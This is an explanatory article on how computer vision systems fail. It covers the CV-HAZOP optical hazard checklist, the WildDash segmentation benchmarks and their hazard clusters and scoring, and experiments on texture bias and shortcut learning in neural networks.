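# Optical hazard checklists and the failures of neural-network vision

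## The optical checklist for computer vision and what it assumes

Computer vision extracts information from images and video, such as how far away a wall is, whether a shape on the road is a person, or which part of a picture is pavement. Cars, factory robots and drones act on this information, so an error can injure someone. Safety engineers therefore want to know in advance which scenes are likely to cause errors. In 2015 a group at the Austrian Institute of Technology in Vienna published a checklist of more than 900 difficulties, most of them described in terms of light, surfaces and cameras. Most computer vision is now done with neural networks, which learn from example images. They are subject to the difficulties on the list and to others that come from the examples.

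Two imagined frames from a car's front camera show the difference. In the first, the car has just come out of an underpass into low sun. The road, the sky and a man crossing have merged into white, and the software reports an empty road. In the second, the light is even, the lens is clean, and a woman is crouching at the kerb to tie her shoe. Anyone looking at the picture can see that she is a person, but the software labels her a litter bin with 94% confidence.

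The error in the sunlit frame has an *optical cause*, meaning that something removed or distorted information before the algorithm received the image. Glare, fog and motion blur do this, and a person given only the same frame might miss the man too. The litter bin error has a *learned cause*. The image contains all the information needed, and the fault lies in what the network learned from its training data, which perhaps included thousands of people standing and walking but hardly any crouching. Many real failures have both causes. Rain hides some detail and also makes a street look unlike the dry streets in the training data, so telling which effect caused the failure can require experiments on the image itself.

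### From guidewords to a list of hazards

The Vienna group adapted its method from the chemical industry. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, engineers divide a plant into parts and list the parameters that describe how each part works. They combine every parameter with a fixed set of *guidewords*, short prompts such as "no", "more" or "reverse" that help them imagine deviations from the intended design. For a pipe that carries cooling water to a reactor, one parameter is "flow". "No flow" could mean a stopped pump and an overheating reactor, so the team asks for a temperature alarm. "Reverse flow" could mean chemicals pushed back into the water supply, so the team asks for a one-way valve. Most engineers would think of the stopped pump without HAZOP, so the method is more useful for finding problems like the backflow, which they might miss.

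In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied this procedure to cameras and algorithms. They chose HAZOP over other risk analyses because it works even when analysts start out knowing little about a system, and because its guidewords stimulate the imagination. There are about 10 to the power of 739,811 possible greyscale images of 640 by 480 pixels, so testers have to group images that pose the same difficulty into classes and test a representative of each. In a short article for *ERCIM News*, Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger give all images that contain a glare as an example of such a class. They hope that testing on the right 100 kilometres of road can replace testing on a million. That saving depends on the images in a class behaving alike, so that a system that copes with one glare will cope with the next.

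To find the classes, the group modelled vision as a flow of information. Light leaves its sources, crosses a medium such as air or water, and strikes objects, perhaps several in turn. It then reaches the observer (the camera), which turns it into digital data for the algorithm to process. Information can be lost at every step. In this model, hazards are "all circumstances and relations that cause a loss of information". A *visual hazard* is an element or relation in a scene that is difficult for vision algorithms, which the group compares to an optical illusion for humans.

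The model has seven "locations" because it separates single objects from relations between objects, and the camera's optics and mechanics from its electronics. The authors defined 52 parameters across these locations and combined each with 17 guidewords, giving 884 combinations. The guidewords were the seven standard ones plus additions for space and time, such as "close", "behind" and "faster". Nine experts worked through the combinations over a year, with at least three of the authors on each location, and compared and discussed their results. One combination can yield several meanings, and the experts judged 947 of the resulting entries meaningful.

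The later online list, the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, has 1,470 rows. Part of the difference probably comes from the list's layout, since a meaning with several consequences takes up several rows, and many rows only refer the reader to another row. The rows are divided as follows.

| Location | Rows | An example, simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Light sources | 178 | A light is too strong and overexposes the objects it falls on |
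| Medium | 97 | The air holds more particles than expected and hides objects |
| Object | 261 | A surface has no texture, so texture-based methods fail |
| Objects | 235 | More objects than expected block the view of one another |
| Observer, optics and mechanics | 348 | Dirt on the lens creates a false pattern |
| Observer, electronics | 158 | A long exposure blurs whatever moves |
| Algorithm | 193 | Training stopped too early, so the system misreads situations it did not learn |

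Row 125, for example, applies the guideword "more" to the parameter "intensity" at the location "light sources", which gives the meaning that a light source is too strong. The consequence is too much light in the scene, and the hazard is overexposure of the lit objects. The sensor elements under the bright areas have reached their maximum, so a white shirt and a white van behind it produce the same number, and no later processing can recover the difference.

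A tester then asks whether the hazard applies to a particular task and, if it does, looks for an example in the existing test images. If there is none, the entry informally describes the new picture needed, which would show the relevant objects under a light strong enough to overexpose them. The share of relevant hazards that a dataset contains measures how complete it is.

### Where the checklist files a hazard

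Every hazard in vision leads to a wrong output from the algorithm, so a list organised by final symptom would be useless. Zendel and colleagues therefore attribute each hazard to the location where it first occurred. If the sun blinds the camera and the software misses a pedestrian, the entry belongs under light sources, even though the error appeared in the software's output.

The rule is sensible, but it also directs analysts' attention towards optical causes. The algorithm comes last in the chain, so analysts attribute a failure to it only when they find no earlier origin, and they look for earlier origins among lights, air, surfaces and lenses. More than half of the online list, 781 rows, concerns light sources, the medium and the camera. Another 496 rows concern objects, and 214 of those deal with colour, reflection, transparency, shadow or polarisation. Zendel (2023) describes this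 emphasis in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, where he says that hazards in this work mostly mean reduced sensor data quality.

The model in the 2015 paper also assumes that all the necessary data about the scene, and every interpretation needed to make sense of it, exist at the outset. Later steps can only lose some of them. For the algorithm, the paper's examples of loss are rounding errors and integration. This model is a poor fit for errors with a learned cause. The crouching woman was in the image, but the network never had the right interpretation to lose.

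The assumption did little harm in stereo matching, the task on which the group first tested the list. Stereo matching measures depth from two cameras mounted side by side. The algorithm looks for pixels, one in each image, that show the same point of the scene. The sideways shift between them, the disparity *d*, gives the distance by triangulation: *Z = fB/d*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels and *B* is the distance between the cameras. The six algorithms in the test matched small patches of the images using hand-designed rules, without learning from labelled examples, as was usual at the time. Such a method fails when a patch has no distinguishing detail left or when the two cameras catch different reflections, and loss of information describes these failures well.

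Six experts reduced the 947 entries to 289 that were relevant to stereo vision and visible in test data. They searched three public datasets and found 34 of the hazards in Middlebury 2006, 57 in Middlebury 2014 and 76 in KITTI, a set of road scenes, so even the best of the three covered only about a quarter. Most of what they found was overexposure, underexposure, lack of texture and occlusion. The experts outlined the affected areas, and the group counted the pixels where an algorithm's disparity was wrong by more than two pixels. For every algorithm on every dataset, the error rate inside the outlines was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate for the whole image. Boxes of the same size at random positions gave roughly the same error rates as whole images, so the size of the outlined areas does not explain the effect.

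The evidence from the road scenes is the weakest. KITTI's correct distances come from a laser scanner, and reflections and very dark surfaces disturb lasers as well as cameras, so correct values were available for only 37% of the pixels inside the outlines. The Middlebury results are cleaner, with factors from 1.15 to 1.97. Experts with this checklist can evidently find the places where geometric algorithms perform poorly. The experiment did not test systems that had to recognise objects.

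### How a neural network arrives at an answer

Neural networks took over the task of recognition. A network is a long chain of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, people collect images and label each with the right answer, such as "car", "bicycle" or "person". The network turns the pixel values of an image into one score *z* per class. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, where the probability of class *k* is exp(*z*ₖ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*) over all classes. The training program compares the result with the label and adjusts every weight slightly to make the right class more probable. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. Nobody specifies which features of a person matter, so the network can use any regularity in the pictures that raises the score of the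 right label.

The network's output therefore depends on the *training distribution*, the range and frequency of images from which it learned. The network's *confidence* is the probability it assigns to its answer. A network is *calibrated* if, for example, the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Calibration is an average over many images, usually ones similar to the training data, so it does not guarantee that the answer for any single frame is right. The formula also divides the full 100% among the classes on the list. Unless the designers provide for "none of these", an object that belongs to no listed class is still assigned to one, sometimes with high confidence.

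*Classification* means naming the main content of an image. Driving systems also need detection and segmentation. In *detection*, the network draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a confidence score. The system discards boxes that score below a threshold, so a pedestrian who scores too low is missing from the output. In *segmentation*, the network assigns a class such as road, sidewalk, car or person to every pixel, so that a planning program can work out where the car may drive. WildDash, a driving benchmark that the Vienna group later built with the checklist, tests segmentation.

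### What the checklist contains about learning

Several of the checklist's entries about objects go beyond optics, describing scenes that a perfect camera would record perfectly. In row 283, an object is out of place for its surroundings and the algorithm cannot deal with it. In row 346, the algorithm fails to recognise an object in an unusual orientation. In row 455, an object has a completely different texture from the expected one, and the algorithm confuses it with something else. Row 552 covers unexpected objects in general. None of these requires any loss of light, so in practice the experts went further than their definition of a hazard.

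Some of the optical rows also involve training data. According to row 198, a medium that tints the light can cause missed detections because the training images were taken in unfiltered light. Row 1,225 covers the possibility that the sensor noise in the training data may differ from the noise in use. In both cases, the optics create a gap between the training distribution and the world.

The algorithm location has 193 rows, of which 141 concern settings, stored history, calibration, timing and the computer that runs the software. The other 52, rows 1,334 to 1,385, come under the parameter "models" and describe many of the problems later seen in neural networks. These include training data with wrong labels, a trained model that covers too few variants of a task, a model that treats a singular event as typical, and incorrect confidences. Another row describes systems that keep learning in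 operation and come to treat a recurring critical situation as normal.

These 52 rows are sound warnings, but they give a tester little to work with because none names a kind of object or a setting. Row 125 specifies what to photograph, but row 1,378 is only a warning that unlearned situations are more likely to be misinterpreted, without examples of such situations. A team could tick it off after a general discussion of its training data and never consider a crouching pedestrian. The object rows are more helpful, since "unusual orientation" can prompt someone to think of people who have fallen over, but the analyst still has to come up with that example.

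Zendel and colleagues considered the list unfinished. They expected users to rewrite generic entries for a given task, add specialised hazards, and feed back lessons from systems in operation. The method could have produced a missing entry if the analysts had chosen other parameters, so a gap in the list does not by itself count against the method, though it does matter to an engineer who works through the published list.

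The sunlit frame is an easy case for that engineer because row 125 describes it almost exactly. The woman at the kerb is harder. Row 383 describes an object whose shape is completely different from the expected one. An imaginative analyst might read that and think of a person tying a shoe, while another would think of a bent signpost and look no further. Benchmarks, laboratory experiments and accidents have since revealed many real failures of both kinds, and for each one we can ask whether this checklist would have prompted anyone to look for it.

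## WildDash: a driving benchmark built from the optical checklist

The Vienna group also applied the checklist to neural networks. In 2018 they published WildDash, a segmentation benchmark with a fixed set of test images, known correct answers and a public ranking of submitted systems. In 2022 they described WildDash 2, which has more than twenty times as many images.

Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2018) argue in *WildDash* that a list of hazards written by people is useful for testing a system whose rules nobody wrote. When a network makes a mistake, engineers can rarely trace the reason through its weights, but they can label every test image with the difficulties that a person sees in it and count failures per label. If a network fails on a significant number of images labelled "overexposed", they can assume that it is not robust against overexposure, without knowing how it works inside.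 Where learned systems put lives at risk, the group writes, "a systematic approach comprehensible to humans for testing these components is essential".

The argument works as well for a label unrelated to optics, such as "person crouching", as it does for "glare", provided someone thinks of the label and finds enough pictures to go with it.

### From the checklist to ten clusters

The group first adapted the general checklist to one task, segmenting a single colour image from a vehicle's forward-facing camera. The classes follow those of Cityscapes, a widely used dataset of Central European streets. The group dropped most hazards that involve time, because the algorithm never receives a sequence of images. It then rewrote the remaining relevant entries so that each described a concrete difficulty in a road scene.

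The group merged hazards with similar effects into ten clusters, because real videos contain too few examples to test every hazard separately and a picture often does not reveal which hazard caused an effect. If a car is blurred, for example, it may have moved or the camera may have been out of focus. The table lists the clusters with one network's 2018 scores, where higher is better.

| Cluster | What it covers | None | Low | High | Impact |
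|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Motion, poor focus, compression | 29.0 | 32.2 | 26.6 | 0.17 |
| Coverage | Snow, leaves or unusual markings on the road | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 0.08 |
| Distortion | Lens effects, such as a wide angle | 31.4 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 0.15 |
| Hood | The car's own bonnet in view | 32.9 | 27.8 | 22.4 | 0.32 |
| Occlusion | Objects hidden by others or cut off by the frame | 26.4 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 0.05 |
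| Overexposure | Glare, halos, areas too bright | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 0.47 |
| Underexposure | Twilight and night | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 0.34 |
| Particles | Fog, rain or snow in the air | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 0.03 |
| Windscreen | Smudges, raindrops, reflections of the interior | 31.8 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 0.12 |
| Variations | Objects that look unusual for their class | 29.0 | 30.7 | 27.9 | 0.09 |

Eight of the clusters concern how the camera forms the image or what blocks its view. Coverage is different because a snow-covered road can be sharp in the picture but look unlike a road. Variations is the only cluster about the appearance of objects. The 2019 paper *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift* gives the example of a tank truck, which looks different from most trucks. The checklist's separate rows for odd textures, unusual orientations and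 unexpected objects presumably all had to fit into this one cluster, whereas windscreen trouble and the car's own bonnet each got their own.

The group searched YouTube for dashcam videos with at least one hazard, picked about 1,800 frames and narrowed them to 211 driving scenes. They published the right answers for 70 of these and kept the answers for the other 141 secret, for use in the ranking. For every frame, they rated the severity of each cluster as "none", "low" or "high". "High" meant that the hazard clearly affected large parts of the image, or the appearance of people or vehicles.

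### How the benchmark measures a hazard

Each score in the table is the *intersection over union*, or IoU, averaged over all classes. For one class, the IoU is the number of pixels that both the network and the correct labeling assign to the class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. If a car covers 100 pixels and the network marks 100 pixels as car, 80 of them correctly, the IoU is 80/120, or 67%.

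The group then compares the scores for images of different severity:

impact = 1 − min(low, high) / max(none, low)

For overexposure, the network scored 32.2 on images without the hazard, 23.5 at low severity and 17.0 at high severity. To calculate the impact, the formula divides the smaller of the low and high scores by the larger of the none and low scores, then subtracts the result from 1. This gives 1 − 17.0/32.2 = 0.47, so the network lost almost half its score. The low-severity score is considered for both the numerator and the denominator because these images are borderline cases. The 2018 paper prints the formula with "none" and "high" swapped, which would make the impact of overexposure zero. The version on the WildDash website has a reversed sign but otherwise reproduces the published figures.

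The formula never gives a negative impact, so even a hazard that made no difference or helped gets zero or a positive value. The smaller of "low" and "high" cannot exceed "low", and the larger of "none" and "low" cannot fall below it, so chance differences between groups of images also count as harm. Severe coverage has an impact of 0.08 in the table, although the network scored better on severely covered roads than on clear ones. The same is true of occlusion. For variations, comparing "high" directly with "none" reduces the published impact from 0.09 to 0.04. The large impacts of overexposure and underexposure are much more convincing, since the score falls from each severity level to the next. The whole table is based on only 141 driving scenes, so the small impacts carry little information.

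Another comparison in the same paper gives clearer evidence that some failures come from training. The group trained the same kind of network on two collections of about 3,000 images each, one from Cityscapes and one from Mapillary Vistas, which has street scenes from all over the world. The Cityscapes network, which had scored 63.8 on Cityscapes itself, scored 15.4 on the secret WildDash scenes, while the Mapillary network scored 27.4. Both networks were tested on the same images, with the same glare and blur, so the 12-point difference must come from training.

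The scores for different kinds of road are harder to interpret. The network in the table, trained on 18,000 Mapillary images, did worst in tunnels, scoring 19.6 there compared with 31.3 in cities. The group attributes this partly to low light and surfaces without texture, and partly to the rarity of tunnels in the training images. Either the optical conditions or the lack of training examples could lower the score, and the benchmark has no label that separates the two.

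### WildDash 2 and its thinnest cluster

Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, enlarged the benchmark to 5,032 frames. They searched public dashcam videos from more than 150 countries, with special attention to regions that other datasets neglect and to difficult scenes. They published 4,256 frames with labels for training and kept the labels for the other 776 secret.

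The new task, *panoptic segmentation*, also requires the network to separate individual objects, so that a row of parked cars becomes several cars instead of one patch labelled "car". The score is *panoptic quality*, or PQ. A region that the network marks counts as a match if it has the same class as a region in the right answer and an IoU above 0.5 with it. Then

PQ = (sum of the IoUs of all matches) / (matches + ½ false alarms + ½ misses)

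If a network matches three objects with IoUs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, misses one and detects one that isn't there, its PQ is 2.4 / (3 + ½ + ½), or 60%.

The group trained a network on Mapillary Vistas until its results stopped improving, then trained it further on 3,618 frames from WildDash 2 and as many from Mapillary. The network's PQ on the secret frames rose from 37.6% to 42.2%, while its PQ on Mapillary's own test images fell by one point. The group used the impact formula to compute the drop in PQ for every cluster, before and after the extra training.

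They also used the Mann–Whitney test to check whether images with and without a hazard differed in difficulty. The test ranks the images by score to determine whether one group tends to rank lower. It yields a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least this large if the hazard had no effect. They treat values below 0.05 as significant.

| Cluster | Frames with high severity | Drop before | p | Drop after | p |
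|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 6.0% | 22.6% | 0.003 | 15.5% | 0.059 |
| Coverage | 10.6% | 46.6% | 0.0002 | 21.0% | 0.0008 |
| Distortion | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.097 | 0.0% | 0.091 |
| Hood | 18.9% | 8.8% | 0.069 | 6.3% | 0.019 |
| Occlusion | 41.0% | 3.3% | 0.020 | 2.6% | 0.117 |
| Overexposure | 8.2% | 15.7% | 0.006 | 6.7% | 0.060 |
| Underexposure | 6.7% | 28.4% | 0.0003 | 11.0% | 0.006 |
| Particles | 1.9% | 30.0% | 0.0007 | 14.8% | 0.060 |
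| Windscreen | 4.1% | 28.7% | 0.002 | 26.3% | 0.003 |
| Variations | 0.5% | 12.3% | 0.150 | 6.1% | 0.112 |

Before the extra training, seven of the ten clusters had a significant effect. These results support the optical approach, because the hazards that experts derived from a model of light and cameras also impair networks that learned from examples.

The variations cluster did not produce a significant result, probably because it had too few images. Severe cases make up 0.5% of the frames, about 25 in the whole dataset, so only three or four are in the secret test set if they are spread evenly. Overexposure caused a drop of similar size, 15.7%, but with many more images its p-value was 0.006. The 12.3% drop for variations may therefore be real, but the benchmark cannot be used to confirm it. This is a serious limit because variations is the only cluster that directly tests whether a network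 can cope with unusual objects.

The checklist had prompted the experts to consider this hazard, but they had trouble finding pictures of it. Zendel and colleagues list the shortage among the limitations of WildDash 2 and explain that unusual vehicles and people rarely occur. Examples are also hard to search for. Someone who wants fog can search for videos of foggy drives, but no single search term covers everything that looks odd.

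The group's attempt to automate the search had the same weakness. They trained ten classifiers, one per cluster, to pick out frames with hazards from raw video. The bonnet classifier found 187 of the 206 severe cases in the validation images. The variations classifier found none of the 4 severe cases and only 7 of the 60 mild ones, yet its accuracy was 94% because it labelled almost every frame "none", which was usually correct. For six clusters, including overexposure and underexposure, the classifiers cut the work of finding interesting frames by a factor of about ten. Variations is not one of those six, so a team that relies on these tools will collect optical hazards faster than unusual objects.

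### Snow on the road and rain on the glass

The extra training reduced the drop for coverage from 46.6% to 21.0%, but it reduced the drop for windscreen effects only from 28.7% to 26.3%.

The difference fits the distinction between learned and optical causes. A road under snow or leaves is still visible, but Mapillary's images mostly show clear weather, so the network had probably seen too few such roads to recognise them. Training on more examples can correct that. A raindrop on the windscreen covers part of the scene, and a reflection mixes a second picture into it. More examples cannot recover what was behind them.

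Other rows of the table fit this pattern less well. The drop for underexposure shrank from 28.4% to 11.0%, a larger relative improvement than for coverage, and the drops for overexposure and particles roughly halved too. All three hazards belong to the optical side of the checklist. But a dark image often still contains faint differences between a person and the background, and a network trained mostly in daylight may never have learned to use them. Many images in these clusters may therefore have been hard partly because of the optics and partly because of the training. The windscreen result stands out because it is the only large drop that barely changed.

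Several other explanations are possible. A frame can belong to more than one cluster, and snow on the road often comes with snow in the air, so part of the improvement for one hazard may have come from learning about another. The windscreen cluster combines smudges, drops, wipers and reflections, which may each need many examples. The group did not test whether the difference between the two improvements was larger than chance would produce. They also did not train a comparison network for the same extra time on Mapillary alone. Retraining can show that a network had more to learn about a kind of scene, but the remaining error may come from lost information or from too few examples.

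### Pictures on which the right answer is "invalid"

WildDash also contains *negative test cases*, images outside the system's task, for which the correct output is "invalid" or low confidence. The idea comes from software testing, where engineers feed a program nonsense to check that it reports an error. Vision benchmarks had rarely done this. Cityscapes, for example, ignores every region without a valid class, so an image made up entirely of such regions does not affect the score. Ordinary scoring also rewards guessing, because a guess may be right, while reporting failure never improves the score.

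The first WildDash had 15 negative cases. Some were street scenes that had been turned upside down, converted to black and white, or cut up and rearranged. Others showed noise, an error message or a close-up of a white wall. The rest had nothing to do with driving a car, such as an aquarium and a close-up of an anthill. WildDash 2 has 144 negative cases, including views from drones, paintings of road scenes and an indoor volleyball match.

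For each pixel in a negative test case, WildDash accepts either "invalid" or the label that a careful person would give it. Accepting only "invalid" would be unfair, because an upside-down street still contains a recognisable road. Negative cases make up 18.6% of the overall score, which matches their share of the secret test set.

The upside-down street is one of the benchmark's clearest examples of a failure caused by what a network has learned. Turning a picture over destroys no detail, and a person can still tell the road from the sky, but the network labeled the top of the image as a conflicting mixture of the two. Zendel and colleagues explain that it had partly learned to rely on position. The sky is nearly always at the top of pictures taken from a car, so training rewarded the network for using position as a cue. At the top of the upside-down picture, position suggested sky but texture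 suggested road.

This result comes from one picture, which the group judged by eye, and a car's camera is seldom upside down. It matters because the same tendency might also cause errors in ordinary scenes, such as when a steep hill fills the upper part of the view. The checklist has a related row about objects in unusual orientations, but a reader would more likely think of an overturned car than of an entire scene turned upside down. None of the ten clusters covers this failure, which the group found because they had added images that the system was not supposed to handle.

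The network was noticeably less confident on the altered and unrelated images than on normal ones, so a designer could discard labels below a certain confidence. The WildDash website suggests this as a quick and dirty fix for networks that have no "invalid" class, and requires participants to apply the same rule to all images.

Robustness to hazards and caution on negative cases are different abilities. Bevandić, Oršić and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation*, compared nine entries in the WildDash 2 ranking for ordinary segmentation. Their latest network had the best score on normal driving images, 51.6, and the smallest average loss from hazards, 6%. On negative images it scored only 29.0, while a competitor that lost 8% to hazards scored 40.8. Anyone choosing between the two by the average over the ten clusters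 alone would have picked the network that was worse at recognising unfamiliar scenes.

Training on pictures from outside road traffic seems to help with WildDash's negative images. *Automated Label Unification for Multi-Dataset Semantic Segmentation with GNNs* (2024) describes a network trained on seven datasets, including everyday photographs and indoor scenes. Without training on WildDash, it scored 43.4 on the negative images, more than any of the nine earlier entries, although its 41.2 on normal driving images was well below the best. A version trained on a different mixture that included WildDash frames scored 44.6 on the negative images and 52.2 on the normal ones. One likely reason is that such a network can assign unfamiliar pixels to classes like "table" or "boat", which the evaluation converts to "invalid". Bevandić and colleagues regard WildDash as a forerunner of later datasets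 for detecting anomalies in images.

### What the group did next

In his thesis, Zendel names five lines of further work: a version of the checklist for laser scanners, the continued operation of the WildDash ranking, more data for trams and trains, a tool for removing near-duplicate images, and the Robust Vision Challenge, a competition in which one network must do well on several benchmarks. Networks can learn the peculiarities of a single benchmark and score well without mastering the task, and the competition addresses this weakness. The railway data add new kinds of scene. The five do not include expanding the list of hazards related to scene content or filling the variations cluster.

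In April 2026 the WildDash ranking for panoptic segmentation had three entries. Zendel had trained the top one, *seamseg_rvcsubset*, as a baseline, and its WildDash page describes it as "not a proper submission". Windscreen effects lowered the three networks' scores by 33% to 39%, and variations lowered them by 12% to 18%. The networks' similar losses on variations are weaker evidence than they seem, because all three were tested on the same few images.

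In *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, Zendel, Huemer and colleagues (2023) asked whether hazards that spoil camera images also disturb LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Engineers often add LiDAR in the hope that it will work when the camera fails. Five experts compiled 136 hazards for LiDAR, each linked to an existing entry for stereo cameras. The group then used the WildDash 2 classifiers to search about 41,000 road scenes for difficult camera images and inspected the matching laser data by hand. Of the 639 frames flagged for particles, 181 also had severe damage in the laser data, often because of spray from wet motorways. Of the 2,691 frames flagged for overexposure, only 4 had severe damage. These results suggest that LiDAR is a better backup against glare than against spray.

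For this search, the group kept only overexposure, underexposure and particles. They left out road coverage and variations because these matter for understanding what a scene contains, and because the dataset lacked the unusual examples needed to test them on both sensors.

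## Texture and background: experiments on what networks look at

The upside-down street in WildDash showed that a network had partly learned to tell road from sky by position. Ordinary photographs rarely reveal such shortcuts because their cues all point to the same label. A photograph of a cat shows a cat's outline and fur, and often a sofa behind it, so a network that relies on any one of the three will label it "cat". Researchers edit pictures so that the cues conflict or one is missing to find out which cue a network depends on.

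Most of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and *convolutional neural networks* (CNNs), which pass small filters over an image and combine their responses layer by layer. Many researchers believed that a CNN's early layers detect edges, later layers assemble them into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers recognise a car by its overall shape.

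### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this belief with *cue-conflict* images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck, and 48 texture photographs, three per category. The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. Textures for manufactured things were often pictures filled with copies of one object, such as many bottles side by side. All four networks tested had classified all these photographs correctly.

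To mix two photographs, the group used a technique called style transfer. A program adjusts the pixels of a new image until a network's filters respond to it in two required ways. At each position, the responses should resemble those to the object photograph, which preserves the arrangement of the parts. The texture comes from a second condition, which uses sums over the whole image:

*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₓ *F*ᵢ(*x*) *F*ⱼ(*x*)

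Here *F*ᵢ(*x*) is the response of filter *i* at position *x*. The sum measures how strongly two patterns occur together but discards where they occur. The program adjusts the new image to bring its sums close to those of the texture photograph. With a cat as the object and elephant skin as the texture, the result is a cat-shaped figure covered in grey wrinkles. The group made 1,280 such images.

People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing, and then clicked one of 16 category icons. The instructions said there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the same images. *Shape bias* is the share of shape answers among all answers that matched either cue:

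shape bias = *n*(shape) / (*n*(shape) + *n*(texture))

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). ResNet-50 labelled the wrinkled cat an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence, and its next two predictions were a lemur and a black swan.

The group then repainted every photograph in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, so the design of the network does not prevent it from using shape. Training on both the repainted and the ordinary photographs, with a final round on the ordinary ones, raised the network's score in a separate object detection test from 70.7 to 75.1. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 76.1% to 76.7%.

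### Why training rewards any cue that works

In 2020 Geirhos and several co-authors named the general problem in a review, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere. Their example is a small network trained to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures arranged in the same way. When the shapes changed corners, it classified the stars as moons, because it had learned to use their position.

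The arithmetic of training explains why this happens. Imagine a simple network that separates cows from camels with two cues, the ground (grass or sand) and the body shape. Each training image changes the weight of a cue by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the right answer. The weight goes up if the cue pointed to the right answer and down if it pointed to the wrong one. Suppose that 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand, while the network's early, crude shape detectors are right 70% of the time. At the start *p* is 0.5, so the average push is

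- for the ground, 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45
- for body shape, 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.20

The weight the network gives to the ground grows more than twice as fast as the weight it gives to the cow's shape. Once the network assigns a cow on grass a probability of 0.98, the remaining error is only 0.02, so that picture barely changes the weights and gives the network little reason to learn what a cow's body looks like. Cows on sand still produce large updates toward shape, but they make up only one in twenty cow pictures. The training procedure does not distinguish cues that belong to the animal from cues that happen to accompany it.

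Small details are enough for a network to achieve most of the usual accuracy on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to contain the outline of an animal. It had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for the normal version. When both kinds of network were trained afresh on the repainted pictures, the modified version scored 10.0% and the normal version 79.0%.

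### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the usual reading of the cue-conflict results. They argue that the transferred "texture" often includes colour and pieces of outline. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture class occupies more of the picture than the shape class. The icons people clicked were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

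They instead weakened one cue in an ordinary photograph and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted overall shape by cutting the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the squares. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They smoothed away fine texture with a filter that preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs in 16 categories. This time people chose from written class names. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each viewer's accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

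| Viewer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| MobileNetV3, a small network | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy on the 6 by 6 shuffle, which leaves the texture inside every square intact. A network that relied mainly on texture should have coped well. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the ResNet-50 depended on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this dependence. In further tests, networks trained on aerial photographs depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour, as one would expect if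 networks adopt whatever cue is useful in their training data.

The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. By the group's own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but a weaker treatment will usually reduce accuracy less. Shuffling also creates a grid of artificial edges that were not in any network's basic training data. The basic ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy when texture was smoothed, ten times the loss for people, so it depended on texture much more than they did.

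### How both results can be true

The two designs measure different things. Suppose a network can identify a cat by either its fur or its ears. Smoothing the fur reduces its accuracy only a little, because it can still use the ears. Replacing the fur with elephant skin gives it evidence for "elephant" while the ears remain evidence for "cat", and it chooses the label with the stronger evidence. So the network could have a low shape bias and still tolerate the loss of texture.

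The groups also define texture and shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as any region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a crowd of bottles is a texture even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues count the outline of a part as local shape. A network that recognises elephants by a pattern of wrinkles a few centimetres wide could be described as using either texture or local shape, so some of the dispute is about what to call the same small details.

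Shape-bias scores also depend on how the conflict images are made. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) removed the borrowed texture from the background, leaving it only on the object. This raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures had raised it on the original test. The ordinary networks had learned nothing new about shape, so part of their low scores came from the background texture.

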